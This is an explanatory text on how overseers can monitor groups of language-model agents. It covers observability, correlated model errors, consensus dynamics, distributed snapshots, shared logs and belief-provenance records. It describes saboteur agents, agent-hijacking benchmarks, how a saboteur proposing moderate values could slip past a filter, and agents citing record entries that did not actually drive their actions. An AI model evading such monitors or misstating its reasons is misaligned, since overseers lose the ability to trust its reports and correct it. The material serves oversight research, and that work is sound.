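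Suppose the overseer knows the update rule, the step and the links, but can read only one of the three agents. Control theorists call a system observable from a set of readings if those readings are enough to work out its entire starting state. *On the reachability and observability of path and cycle graphs* (Parlangeli and Notarstefano, 2011) studies when this is possible for agents arranged in a line or a ring that average with their neighbors.

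An overseer can work out all three starting values from three readings of A, at one end of the line. The readings are 3, 4 and 5. A's first move of 1 was a third of its distance to B, so B must have started at 6. By the same reasoning, A's second move shows that B had reached 7 by then. B therefore rose by 1 in the first round, so its differences from its two neighbours added up to 3. A was 3 below B, so C must have been 6 above B, at 12.

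An overseer who reads B sees 6, 7, 7. The change from 6 to 7 shows that A and C started with a total of 15, and the second 7 adds no information. Starting values of 3 and 12 would produce these readings, but so would 0 and 15, or 7.5 and 7.5. B will stay at 7, so the group looks settled from the first round, when A and C are still six minutes apart. B's 7 accurately predicts where the group will end up, but it reveals little about what A and C currently believe.

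There is a general test for this. Each reading is a weighted sum of the three starting values, a, b and c:

| Round | Reading from A | Reading from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | b |
| 1 | (2a + b)/3 | (a + b + c)/3 |
| 2 | (5a + 3b + c)/9 | (a + b + c)/3 |

For a group of n agents, the overseer takes the first n readings and writes each one's weights as a row of a matrix. The starting state is observable if and only if the matrix has rank n, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A's matrix has rank 3, so its starting state is observable. The last two rows of B's matrix are identical, which reduces its rank to 2 and makes its starting state unobservable.

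B can't distinguish the ends because the line is symmetric around it. If A and C swapped values, B's readings would not change. *Observability of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Relative Measurements* (2024) relates this kind of failure to the symmetry of the network in general. For lines, Parlangeli and Notarstefano found that observing an end agent is always enough, and that observing any one agent is enough if and only if the number of agents is a power of two. In a line of three, only the best-connected agent is not enough on its own. On any ring, two neighbouring agents are enough.

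Because the links run both ways, an outsider could steer the whole group through the same agents that reveal every agent's value. Parlangeli and Notarstefano prove this equivalence and note that it matters for security. An outsider who controlled A's value could eventually bring all three agents to any values they chose, but controlling only B would not be enough.

The calculation is also sensitive to errors in the readings. C's starting value makes up only a ninth of A's third reading, so any error in that reading grows ninefold when the overseer solves for C. If A reported 5.5 instead of 5, the overseer would put C's starting value at 16.5 rather than 12. With ten agents in a line, the same error would grow almost 20,000-fold when the overseer solved for the agent at the far end. The rank test shows that the readings determine the answer in principle, but an overseer with rounded or noisy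 readings would want to read several agents.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The precision of the combined estimates depends on the agents' errors being independent. Suppose A has no evidence and just repeats B's estimate of 6, with its variance of 4. The inverse-variance rule combines the two into 6 with a variance of 2, although neither agent has learned anything. Forsling and colleagues call this naive fusion. If A and B keep exchanging and combining their estimates, the variance halves each time. After five rounds in total, both would calculate a typical error of about 21 seconds, although their only evidence is B's original estimate, which has a typical error of two minutes.

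The copied evidence also distorts the estimate once C joins. Combining 6, 6 and 12 gives 8 instead of 9, with a variance of 1.33 instead of 2. Averaging consensus prevents repeated messages from inflating confidence, because it counts each agent's starting value once however many messages the agents exchange. But it would still count B's evidence twice if A started with a copy.

If the agents knew how strongly their errors were correlated, they could correct for it. Two estimates with the same variance P and an error correlation of ρ combine into one with variance P(1 + ρ)/2. For B and C, the combined variance is 2 if their errors are independent, 3 if the correlation is 0.5, and 4 if the estimates are copies. The agents could also attach a list of sources to every estimate, as some shared records do, but Forsling and colleagues point out that in large networks it quickly becomes impossible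 to track which sensor contributed what.

Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed in the 1990s, does not need to know the correlation. It gives the two estimates weights that add up to one:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x/P = ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂

Here ω is a number between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make the combined variance as small as possible. For normal distributions, this rule is the same as logarithmic opinion pooling. It averages the information instead of adding it, so combining B's estimate with A's copy of it gives 6 with a variance of 4, which is correct. If neither original estimate understates its variance, the combined estimate won't either, whatever the correlation between them.

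This guarantee makes the combined estimate less precise. If B and C really are independent, covariance intersection with equal weights still gives an estimate of 9, but with a variance of 4 instead of 2. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through the same case with two estimates that each have a variance of 1, and the combined variance is still 1. If one estimate is more precise than the other, the method keeps the more precise one and discards the other. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method treats all the data as completely correlated, so it can't benefit from any that is independent.

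Covariance intersection helps more when agents know about different things. Suppose B and C each estimate when the outage started and ended. B knows the start well (variance 1) and the end poorly (variance 9), and C is the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 for each time, or 3.6 in total, compared with a total of 10 for either agent alone. The inverse-variance rule would give 0.9 for each time, but that is right only if the errors are independent. The cautious method therefore loses less precision in groups whose members specialise than the one-number example suggests.

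No choice of weights can correct a mistaken variance. If B's clock is five minutes fast and B doesn't know it, both rules will carry that error into the result.

### How independent are language models' errors?

Language-model agents rarely report the variances and correlations these formulas need. An agent that writes "the outage probably began around 14:06" has not given a variance. The overseer can ask for one, but the answer will also be generated text, and the overseer can check its accuracy only by comparing many such answers with known outcomes. Correlation between agents' errors is easier to study, because researchers can ask many models the same questions and compare their mistakes.

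*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models make the same mistake, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349. It considers only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on many right answers. In the smaller collection, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so buying from several suppliers may not provide independent opinions.

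Later measurements point the same way:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The models may have seen the answers to some of the questions in training.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.
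- In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged whether software packages involved cryptography. The correlation between their answers was about 0.52, and the five together were worth about 1.6 independent judgments.

The last figure comes from a standard formula for the effective size of a group, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between them. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies the formula to repeated answers from a single model and reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97. At 0.53, a thousand copies are equivalent to 1.9 independent agents, and at 0.97 to barely more than one.

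Adding agents cannot fix this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the variance of the share of agents that are right, if each is right with probability p:

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

If the agents are independent, this variance falls towards zero as the group grows, so the majority view in a large group is very reliable when p is above one half. If they are correlated, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. Likewise, in the outage case, if each agent's estimate has a variance of 4 and the correlation is 0.5, the variance of the average can't fall below 2, however many agents there are. Two independent agents would be enough to reach 2.

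These studies gave every model the same question and the same information, which is close to the worst case. A, B and C look at different data, so their errors should be less alike, although three copies of one model might all misread a timestamp the same way. The number of separate sources behind a conclusion is therefore more informative than the number of agents that hold it. If twenty agents have read the same network data, an overseer should treat them as roughly one witness.

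Correlated errors also affect an overseer who uses one model to check others. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company or family. A monitor that runs on the same model as the group it monitors may therefore confirm the errors that the overseer most needs to find.

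### Do language models average?

The calculations for the line of three also assumed that agents move towards one another by a known rule. Averaging consensus is the engineers' version of a model of human opinion that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Two studies from 2026 test whether it describes language models.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had agents discuss topics over various networks and scored the opinion in each message by its sentiment. The agents usually reached consensus, and their disagreement shrank exponentially, at a rate closely related to the one predicted from the network's links. The final opinion depended mainly on the topic and the model's own biases. It hardly depended on the starting opinions, so it differed from the opinion that averaging would have produced.

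Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured the individual updates of eight small open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on 45 claims that were true, false or unsettled. Each model received a chat history in which it had already stated its confidence in a claim, followed by a message with another agent's confidence. Dhayalkar then calculated the model's new confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each possible number, which avoids the noise of sampling one answer at a time. The study made 73,080 measurements, covering seven levels of confidence for both the model and the other agent, four wordings of the message, and controls with no message.

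Under averaging, an agent's new value always lies between its old value and its neighbour's. Depending on the model, 22 to 68 percent of the updates fell outside that range. Some of this was drift that also occurred without any message, but 4 to 38 percent of cases were still violations under a stricter count that allows for drift. When the two agents clearly disagreed, 5 to 24 percent of updates moved away from the other agent's view, which no averaging rule with positive weights can reproduce.

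Small biases in each exchange added up when Dhayalkar ran real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds. On false claims, which were popular myths such as goldfish having a three-second memory, the groups running Gemma 3 4B finished with an average confidence of 0.79, and those running Qwen2.5 7B finished at 0.73. Changing the network connecting the agents moved a model's final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

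Dhayalkar also simulated groups of 10,000 agents, using the measured updates in place of the models. Groups based on four of the eight models mostly came to believe the false claims. For the two smallest models, groups that began with an average confidence of 0.3 ended with the same average as groups that began at 0.7. With the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the average final confidence was 0.30 when the agents phrased their messages assertively and 0.61 when they hedged. Stubborn agents influenced the group much less than averaging predicts. When a tenth of the group always held the true belief, the final average changed by at most 0.15, and the group often failed to agree.

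The two studies are compatible, since one finds that the network affects how fast agents agree and the other finds that it has little effect on what they agree on. Dhayalkar's models are far weaker than the ones that run large teams of agents in late 2026, and the method can't be applied directly to models whose developers don't fully disclose their probabilities. The effects may well differ in size for those models. Still, nothing in the training of a language model makes it preserve the average opinion of a group, so an overseer shouldn't assume that it does.

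This also limits what an overseer can learn by reading a few agents. Solving for C from A's values of 3, 4 and 5 works only because A follows a known rule exactly. If A were a language model that drifted upwards by itself, or reacted more to a confident tone, the same three values would fit many different values of B and C, but the calculation would still return 12.

### Agreement without evidence

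Language-model agents can also agree on a question that has no right answer. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), Giordano De Marzo and colleagues had agents choose between two options with no information to favour either. Öz (2026) describes the procedure in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. Every agent began with one of the options. One at a time, the agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward, and no instruction to agree or to follow the majority.

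Most of the ten models still tended to pick the more popular option, so a small initial lead could grow until the whole group had made the same choice. The researchers measured the strength of this tendency with a single number, the majority force, which depends on the model and the size of the group. Above a critical size, agreement becomes extremely unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. The more capable models generally coordinated in larger groups, so the limits are probably higher for newer models.

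Sometimes a group needs this kind of agreement. If A, B and C have to choose a name for the incident file, any name will do as long as they all use it. But agreement on a file name and agreement on the cause of an outage can look the same to an observer. Three agents may all put the outage at 14:06 because they have three independent clues, or because the first to post wrote 14:06. De Marzo's experiment shows that unanimity can arise with no evidence, but it had no correct answer, so it can't show how often agents would follow a majority against good evidence.

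*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (2026) measures how close the agents' stated positions are to one another, and separately compares the group's outcome with the answer that follows from all the members' information. Researchers can make that comparison in a test because they know what every member knows. In a live incident, the overseer can approximate it by asking each agent for its estimate and evidence before that agent reads the others' answers, then combining the answers outside the group.

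If the agents have already talked, the overseer can restart copies of the group with different opening estimates and the same evidence. If the copies that start with an estimate of 14:03 stay near it, and those that start with 14:12 stay near that, the agents are mostly following one another. If all the copies arrive at 14:07, the cause is either the evidence or a bias built into the model, and the overseer can find out which by changing the evidence and running the group again.

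## Can a group be made to keep one record that people can read?

Because agents keep working while an overseer reads their views, readings taken a few seconds apart can together describe a situation that never existed. One remedy is to coordinate the readings. Another is to have the group keep a single record as it works, so the overseer can read that instead of the agents.

### Reading agents that keep moving

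Suppose A sends B a message handing over the task of checking the western address table. If an overseer reads A just before the message is sent and B just after it arrives, both agents have the task in their notes, so both appear to own it. If the overseer reads A after the message is sent and B before it arrives, neither appears to own it. In reality the task was always in exactly one place: with A, in transit, or with B.

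*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) uses a similar example, a token passed between two computers, to work out when separate readings fit together. Computer scientists call a set of readings a consistent cut if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. The picture with two owners breaks this rule because it shows B receiving a message that A has not yet sent. The picture with no owner follows the rule but is incomplete, because it leaves out the message in transit.

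Chandy and Lamport's algorithm produces a consistent cut along with the messages in transit. It uses markers, special messages that do not affect the work.

1. Any agent can start. It records its own state and then sends a marker to every agent it can message, before it sends anything else.
2. An agent that receives its first marker records its own state at once, and records the link that brought the marker as empty. It then sends markers on all its own outgoing links before any other message.
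3. From the moment it records its state, each agent lists the messages that arrive on each remaining incoming link, until that link's marker arrives. Those messages were in transit.
4. Once every agent has a marker from every incoming link, someone collects the recordings and puts them together.

Suppose B starts a snapshot while the task is on its way from A. B records that it has no task and sends a marker to A. A records that it has no task and sends a marker back. The task reaches B before A's marker does, so B records the task as in transit. If A instead starts the snapshot before handing over the task, A sends its marker first. B then records its state before the task arrives, and the snapshot shows A as the only owner.

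The agents need no shared clock or memory, and they don't have to pause. But a path of links must lead from the starting agent to every other agent, and every link must eventually deliver every message, without errors and in the order sent. If the task could overtake A's marker in the second case, B would already have the task when it recorded its state, and the record would again show two owners.

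The combined snapshot may show a state the group was never in. Suppose A starts a snapshot and then tells C that the load is high. Before A's marker reaches C, C tells A about the 14:00 release. The snapshot will show C's message as sent and A's as unsent, although A sent its message first. Since neither agent had read the other's message, nothing would have changed if C had sent its message first. Chandy and Lamport prove that the group could always have passed from its real state at the start of the snapshot to the recorded state, and from there to its real state at the end.

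This is enough to detect stable properties, which stay true once they become true. For example, if the snapshot shows every agent waiting for another, the group is still deadlocked when the snapshot ends. Beliefs are rarely stable in this sense. Each agent held its recorded view at some moment, but perhaps not at the same moment as the others, and that view may have changed since.

The algorithm also misses any influence that doesn't travel by message. Suppose A records its state and then writes "the database is down" in the incident file. B reads the line, receives the marker and records its own state. The snapshot shows B relying on a line that A had not yet written when it recorded its state. The overseer can fix this by treating the file as another member of the group. Software then handles every read and write as a message and saves the file's contents when a marker arrives.

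No such fix exists for the outside world. If A restarts a server and B notices that logins have recovered, A has influenced B through the server and its users, neither of which forwards markers. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design from Meta for running agents from a log, says that saving the state of such an environment is likely infeasible. Even if the amount of data were manageable, saving it might require stopping every other agent that uses the environment.

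### One log in one order

If the agents post everything important to one log, the overseer has an ordered history and doesn't need snapshots for most purposes. But a log on one machine is lost if the machine fails, and copies on several machines can come to differ. Agreement protocols keep the copies the same. The best known is Lamport's Paxos, which is notoriously hard to follow. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, designed Raft to produce an equivalent result in a way people can understand. Of 43 students who learned both, 33 answered questions about Raft better than questions about Paxos.

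Suppose five servers each keep a copy of the incident log. Under Raft they elect a leader, and every new entry goes through it. The leader gives the entry the next number and sends it to the others. Once a majority has stored the entry, counting the leader, the entry is committed and the servers may act on it.

The majority rule protects the entry if the leader fails. Suppose B's finding about the dead address becomes entry 17, and the leader crashes after copying it to two other servers. A new leader needs three votes out of five. Any three servers include at least one that stored entry 17, because any two majorities of five overlap. A server does not vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own, so no candidate without entry 17 can win.

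In Raft, once one server has applied an entry at a given position in the log, no other server will ever apply a different entry at that position. This holds even when the network delays, loses, duplicates or reorders messages. A group of five servers can keep adding entries after any two fail, but if a third fails, the log stops growing until enough servers recover. Raft assumes that servers fail by stopping, so it doesn't protect against a server that sends false messages. A new leader can overwrite entries that were never committed, so anyone reading a single server's copy needs to know where the committed part ends.

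A committed entry shows that the servers agree on what the entry is and where it belongs. It does not show whether the entry is true or what the agents believe. If A submits "the login database has crashed", the servers will commit the line without checking the database. B may not have read the line, C may have read and doubted it, and A may have since changed its mind.

A shared log is a better guide to the state of the programs Raft was built for than to the beliefs of language-model agents. Those programs are deterministic, so they end up in the same state if they process the same commands in the same order. Language-model agents can read the same log and draw different conclusions. An overseer can use the log to see what the agents could have read and what they reported, but still needs a record of what they concluded.

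### Reaching agreement by discussion

Language-model agents often have to reach agreement by exchanging messages, without a protocol like Raft. Three studies from 2026 tested how well this works when there is no correct answer.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents saw one another's proposals and reasons, proposed again and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if the agents stopped within 50 rounds and all agreed on one of the starting numbers. With no saboteurs, 41.6 percent of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 46.6 percent for groups of four and 33.3 percent for groups of 16. Most failures were stalls, and the agents seldom settled on an invalid number.

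Success depended heavily on both the model and the instructions. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 percent of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. Although there were no saboteurs in these runs, the larger model succeeded in 59.1 percent of them when it was told that saboteurs might exist, compared with 75.4 percent without the warning.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and added a filter from the classical theory of agreement. If up to B agents may be saboteurs, software removes the B highest and B lowest proposals before each honest agent sees them. In one setting with 15 honest agents and two saboteurs, the filter raised agreement from 10 to 100 percent. A filter set for six saboteurs raised agreement from 60 to 100 percent even when there were none. Each figure comes from ten trials, and the saboteurs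 always pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. A saboteur that proposed moderate numbers could get past it.

The third study, *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), gave the agents a reason to disagree. Each of 36 agents chose red or blue and saw only its neighbours' choices. If all 36 matched within 50 rounds, agents whose preferred colour won received £0.20 and the others £0.15. Otherwise nobody received anything. Six older open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games, while ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180. The difference was even larger on the six set-ups that all the models played, where the open models agreed in only 2 of 1,080 games.

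The newer model's results depended on who could see whom:

| Network | Games agreed out of 30, no messages | Games agreed out of 30, messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A few well-connected hubs | 28 | 30 |
| Small world (local links plus shortcuts) | 23 | 30 |
| Nine tight clusters of four | 0 | 18 |

In the clustered network, an agent can be surrounded by its own colour while the next cluster has settled on the other colour. An overseer who read only one cluster would see full agreement even though the group was split. Messages helped ChatGPT because its agents shared information about parts of the network that the recipient could not see. However, private messages between two agents were associated with a lower chance of agreement.

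The studies by Berdoz and by Jones let agents stop once they agreed, so they can't show whether agreement lasts. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives some evidence that it often doesn't. It classifies failures in agents' transcripts and found a flawed group decision in 2,677 of them. In 834 of these, the group's answer was unstable, for example because it changed between rounds without a clear reason in the evidence. In 1,053, the agents agreed because others agreed, or treated the agreement itself as evidence, and in 153 they appeared to agree while a conflict remained unresolved.

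So a group needs software to fix the order and content of its record, because discussion alone won't do this reliably. The agents still have to judge what belongs in it.

### Writing beliefs down

Shared records of conclusions are older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech, around a shared data structure called a blackboard. Separate modules for sounds, words and grammar monitored the blackboard and added hypotheses when they could. Each hypothesis had a rating and links to the ones that supported it, and a scheduler chose which module to run next. Because the modules worked only from the blackboard, anyone who inspected it could see the program's current interpretation of a sentence and the hypotheses that supported it.

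A shared file for language-model agents looks similar, but the agents also have private notes, long transcripts and whatever they learned in training. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) tried to make some of that private material visible. Three agents delivered food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city, and a district's health fell if it ran short of any of them. On each turn an agent could write up to four things: its beliefs about the city, its expectations of the other agents, a message for the shared memory and an action. The other agents received only the message.

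Software then translated the agent's beliefs about the city into logical statements, and a solver checked them against one another and against the rules of the simulation. If the solver found a contradiction, it searched for the smallest set of statements that produced it. A language model then explained the problem in plain words, and the agent tried again, up to three times.

The researchers ran five models with and without the belief check and the expectations. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well in every version, so the additions had little to improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with both. Llama 3.1 8B did best with the expectations alone, and got worse when the researchers added the belief check. They did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, and all five models are now old, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether written beliefs help a group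 of current models perform.

It is more useful as an example of what a logic check can catch. If B wrote both "all links are healthy" and "the western link is down", the solver would flag the contradiction. It would accept "the login database has crashed", true or not, as long as none of B's other beliefs conflicted with it. The solver also checks each agent separately, so A and B could hold opposite beliefs and both pass. Since the beliefs start out as ordinary prose, a vague sentence can lose its meaning when it is translated into logic.

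### Recording where a belief came from

A consistent but false belief does more damage in a shared record than in private notes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's false output can enter a shared environment. A second agent treats it as real, and others adapt to what the second agent does. After a few steps, the falsehood looks like an established fact. To undo this, an overseer needs to trace the belief to its source.

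The Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System (EB-MAS), which Li and colleagues at the University of Liverpool proposed in October 2026, stores that history with every belief. (This is the team with the operational definition of belief, and not the one that built the hidden-profile benchmark.) Its core is a belief graph, in which each node is a belief and the links show how beliefs depend on one another. At any time an agent works only with the part of the graph that the current conversation makes relevant. Each node has five fields, filled in here with invented values for one belief from the outage:

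| Field | What it records | "The login database has crashed" |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How firmly the agent is committed to it | 0.2 |
| Uncertainty | How unsure the agent is about it | 0.5 |
| Evidence | Pointers to what supports it | One timeout alert at 14:05 |
| Source reliability | How far to trust where it came from | 0.6 |
| Vulnerability | How easily framing or pressure could shift it | 0.2 |

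Two kinds of operator change the graph. One adjusts the numbers attached to an existing belief, and the other changes the structure by adding a belief, merging two, or changing which belief explains which. For example, when C reports the 14:00 release, the second kind would add "the release put a wrong address in the table" and link it to "western logins are failing".

A language model acts as the operator, but it can only propose a change. Other software checks the proposal before it enters the record. It looks up the sender, the time and the evidence, and follows each source back to its root. Three messages that all repeat one alert have a single root, so they count as one piece of evidence, which is the record's protection against double counting. The software then scores the quality of the support, Q, and limits how far the strength can move in one step:

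limit = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r)

Here η sets the overall scale, u is the uncertainty and r is a score for signs of pressure in the message, such as urgency, appeals to authority or repetition without new support. The software rejects changes with too little support, and it reduces any change that exceeds the limit to fit within it. If the origin of the evidence is unclear, the software can hold the change for verification, and nobody may act on it or pass it on until it has been verified.

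Suppose the database is listed as crashed in A's note, on a status page and in an automatic summary, and the operator proposes raising the strength of this belief from 0.2 to 0.9. All three reports are based on the timeout alert, so Q is only 0.4. With η = 1, u = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the increase is limited to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the strength rises to 0.36. If the group restarts a database only when the strength is above 0.8, it does not restart this one.

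B then connects to the database and gets a normal reply. This is direct evidence, with a Q of 0.9 and no pressure, so the limit is 0.45 and the proposed drop from 0.36 to 0.05 goes through in full. An overseer who opens the entry can see that a single alert led the group to briefly suspect the database, and which test cleared it.

Repeated increases could still get around a limit on each increase, since four increases of 0.16 would raise a belief's strength from 0.2 to 0.84. The record therefore keeps a history of each belief and compares the belief's total strength with all the evidence collected for it.

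The limit shrinks as uncertainty grows, which is questionable because an agent that knows almost nothing about a question can barely learn from good evidence. A Kalman filter does the reverse, adjusting its estimate most when that estimate is least certain. The caution makes sense as a defense against manipulation, but in an ordinary outage the record might lag behind what the agents have good reason to think.

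After an agent updates its own belief, the group layer moves that belief further towards the group's prevailing view, by an amount that depends on a gate between 0 and 1. The gate closes when the agreement has little evidence behind it, comes from connected sources, looks coordinated or exists in only one cluster of agents. These conditions are sensible, but Li and colleagues don't give a formula for combining them or explain how to estimate the prevailing view in a live group.

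They have tested parts of the system, in the following ways:

- In simulations of two kinds of manipulation, attacks succeeded less often with the checks than without them. The researchers assumed the random processes behind the simulations, so the results mainly show what follows from those assumptions.
- On 1,013 deceptive requests involving images, the checks cut unsafe answers from 67.9 to 8.2 percent and wrongly blocked 2.5 percent of harmless cases. A language model acting as the only check let through 3.7 percent but blocked a quarter of the harmless cases.
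- In 400 attempts to make an agent choose a malicious tool, the checks stopped all of them, but so did a plain list of trusted tools.
- In 240 attacks that built up over four rounds, an agent running GPT-4o mini accepted 74 harmful updates on its own, 24 with a list of trusted sources and none with the full system. The full system blocked none of the 219 legitimate updates that the agent had authorised.

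The last test is the most informative because Li and colleagues also ran it without the tracing of roots and the comparison with total evidence. The number of harmful updates went back to 74, so the improvement depended entirely on those two checks. However, the attacks were the kinds the checks are designed to catch, and the researchers have not yet tried forged origins or a corrupted register of sources. Nobody has tested the group layer on agents that interact.

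### Does the record drive the agents?

A well-kept record can still mislead its readers if the agents act on something else. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found examples of this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, open a door and cross a small grid drawn in text. In three of the failures they describe, it walked into a wall even though it correctly told the researchers that the way was blocked. They asked in a separate run of the model, so the answer and the move may have come from different computations. An overseer who relies on agents' reports has the same problem.

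Written reasoning can also lag behind the decision it describes. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. In the median case, its choice stopped changing about halfway through. For 753 decisions, they could also find where the model committed to a move in writing. The forced choice had almost always settled before that point, by a median of 523 tokens. If C writes "I have decided to undo the release", it may have made that decision some time earlier.

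The same experiments give reason for optimism. When the researchers gave the model the opening of its reasoning from a different decision and then forced it to choose, its choice followed the transplanted text. So the text a model is given can control what it does, even if the text it writes is not always a good guide to what it would have done anyway.

Keeping a record can change how a group behaves. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models that play games from their internal beliefs with models that have the same beliefs written into the prompt. The two versions made quite different choices, and neither earned consistently more. Agents that have to consult a written record of their beliefs will probably behave differently, so tests run before the change may no longer apply.

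The best reply to the objection is to build the system so that agents can't act without the record. In LogAct, a language model proposes an action and a separate program writes it to a durable log. Other programs, called voters, read the proposal and vote on it. A decider counts the votes and writes a commit or an abort to the log, and an executor carries out only committed actions. Each program can write only its own types of entry. An overseer therefore sees every action that goes through the executor before it happens, and can add a voter to stop it.

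Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack agents through the material they read. With a rule-based voter and a language model that could overrule it, the system stopped every unwanted action by the model they tested, but reduced useful work by 3 percent. Attacks that needed no action still succeeded 1.4 percent of the time. The log can also help the agents. Six agents that read one another's logs did 17 percent more work with 41 percent fewer tokens.

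LogAct records what an agent intends to do, but the beliefs behind that intention may stay hidden. Two other designs constrain the beliefs as well. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), a claim enters the agent's state only after the agent has logged a prediction and acted, and ordinary code has matched the prediction with what happened. C could not record "the address table is wrong" just because it seemed likely. It would first have to predict, for instance, that a request to the old address would succeed, and then send one.

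*Belief-State Engine* (2026) goes further and keeps the beliefs outside the language model. A separate module updates the probabilities of the possible situations, and the model decides from those probabilities alone, without the transcript, so an old remark can't sway the decision. But someone has to specify the possible situations in advance. If "wrong entry in the new table" is not among them, the group can't come to believe it. For several agents, the module would also need probabilities for how the others behave, which makes the job much harder.

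Requiring agents to keep a record makes it complete, but they may still cite entries that didn't influence their actions. Suppose the executor lets C undo a release only if C points to an entry in the belief store with a strength above 0.8. C might try to undo the release only because it habitually undoes recent ones, then find a suitable entry and cite it. The record would be in order, but the stated reason would be wrong.

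An overseer can check for this by running a copy of the group on a test system and changing the entry to state that the new address table is correct. If C then drops its plan or looks for another cause, it was probably acting on the original entry. If C goes ahead and searches for a different entry to cite, the belief store does not explain this action.

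## What can be learned from the messages and files that agents leave?

Groups of language-model agents coordinate mostly in ordinary language, so an overseer can read much of what passes between them. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conversable Complexity* that this makes such groups unusual, because complex systems are rarely open to inspection. A grid of simple cells that follow a fixed rule is easy to understand, but each cell can do very little. Language-model agents are much more capable, and although their internal workings are obscure, people can follow the messages they send each other and ask them questions.

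### Six channels of evidence

Najarro and colleagues distinguish six channels through which an observer can study such agents:

- Behavioural: vary the inputs to a model and record how its outputs change.
- Attributional: find which parts of the input, or which components of the model, caused an output.
- Concept-based: find patterns in the activations that each track a single concept.
- Mechanistic: trace the internal circuits that carry out a computation.
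- Agentic: read the agent's written reasoning, and ask it about its decisions.
- Stigmergic: read the traces that agents leave in a shared environment, such as files, tool calls and tools they have built. (Stigmergy is the biologists' word for the way termites and other insects coordinate through marks in their surroundings.)

Najarro and colleagues add two channels, the agentic and the stigmergic, to an older list of four, and these two suit groups best. Both work without access to the model's internals, and the traces agents leave also show how one agent's work reaches another.

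### Rebuilding who influenced whom

An overseer who wants to explain how the outage ended can work backwards from C's decision to undo the 14:00 release. The overseer first lists everything in C's prompt when it acted: its own notes, the release record and the incident file. The next step is to find what C reused. C's reasoning mentions the address where nothing answers, and only B's line in the file contains that fact, so the overseer links B's line to C's action. The overseer then traces B's line to the network data. A few more steps produce a tree of links from the agents' observations to the group's action.

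Some of the links may be wrong, because C may have read a line without using it, and two agents that run the same model may write the same thing independently. The overseer can check by deleting B's line from a copy of the file and running C again. If C still undoes the release, it did not need B's line. Najarro and colleagues point out that agents' notes and files suit such tests because an experimenter can edit them as easily as read them.

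*TerraLingua* (2026) automates much of this work. In its simulated world, 20 agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, where they search for food, talk, reproduce and die after at most 100 steps. They can also leave artifacts, pieces of text that other agents can find, edit or destroy, and that can outlast their creators. A run can produce thousands of artifacts in 3,000 steps, so a language model called the AI Anthropologist analyses the logs afterwards.

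For each new artifact, the AI Anthropologist examines the creator's memory, observations and reasoning at the time. It then links the artifact to any earlier ones that the creator reused, modified or directly referred to. In one run, the links lead from notes about first encounters to ideas for shared projects, and then to a formal protocol for sharing energy.

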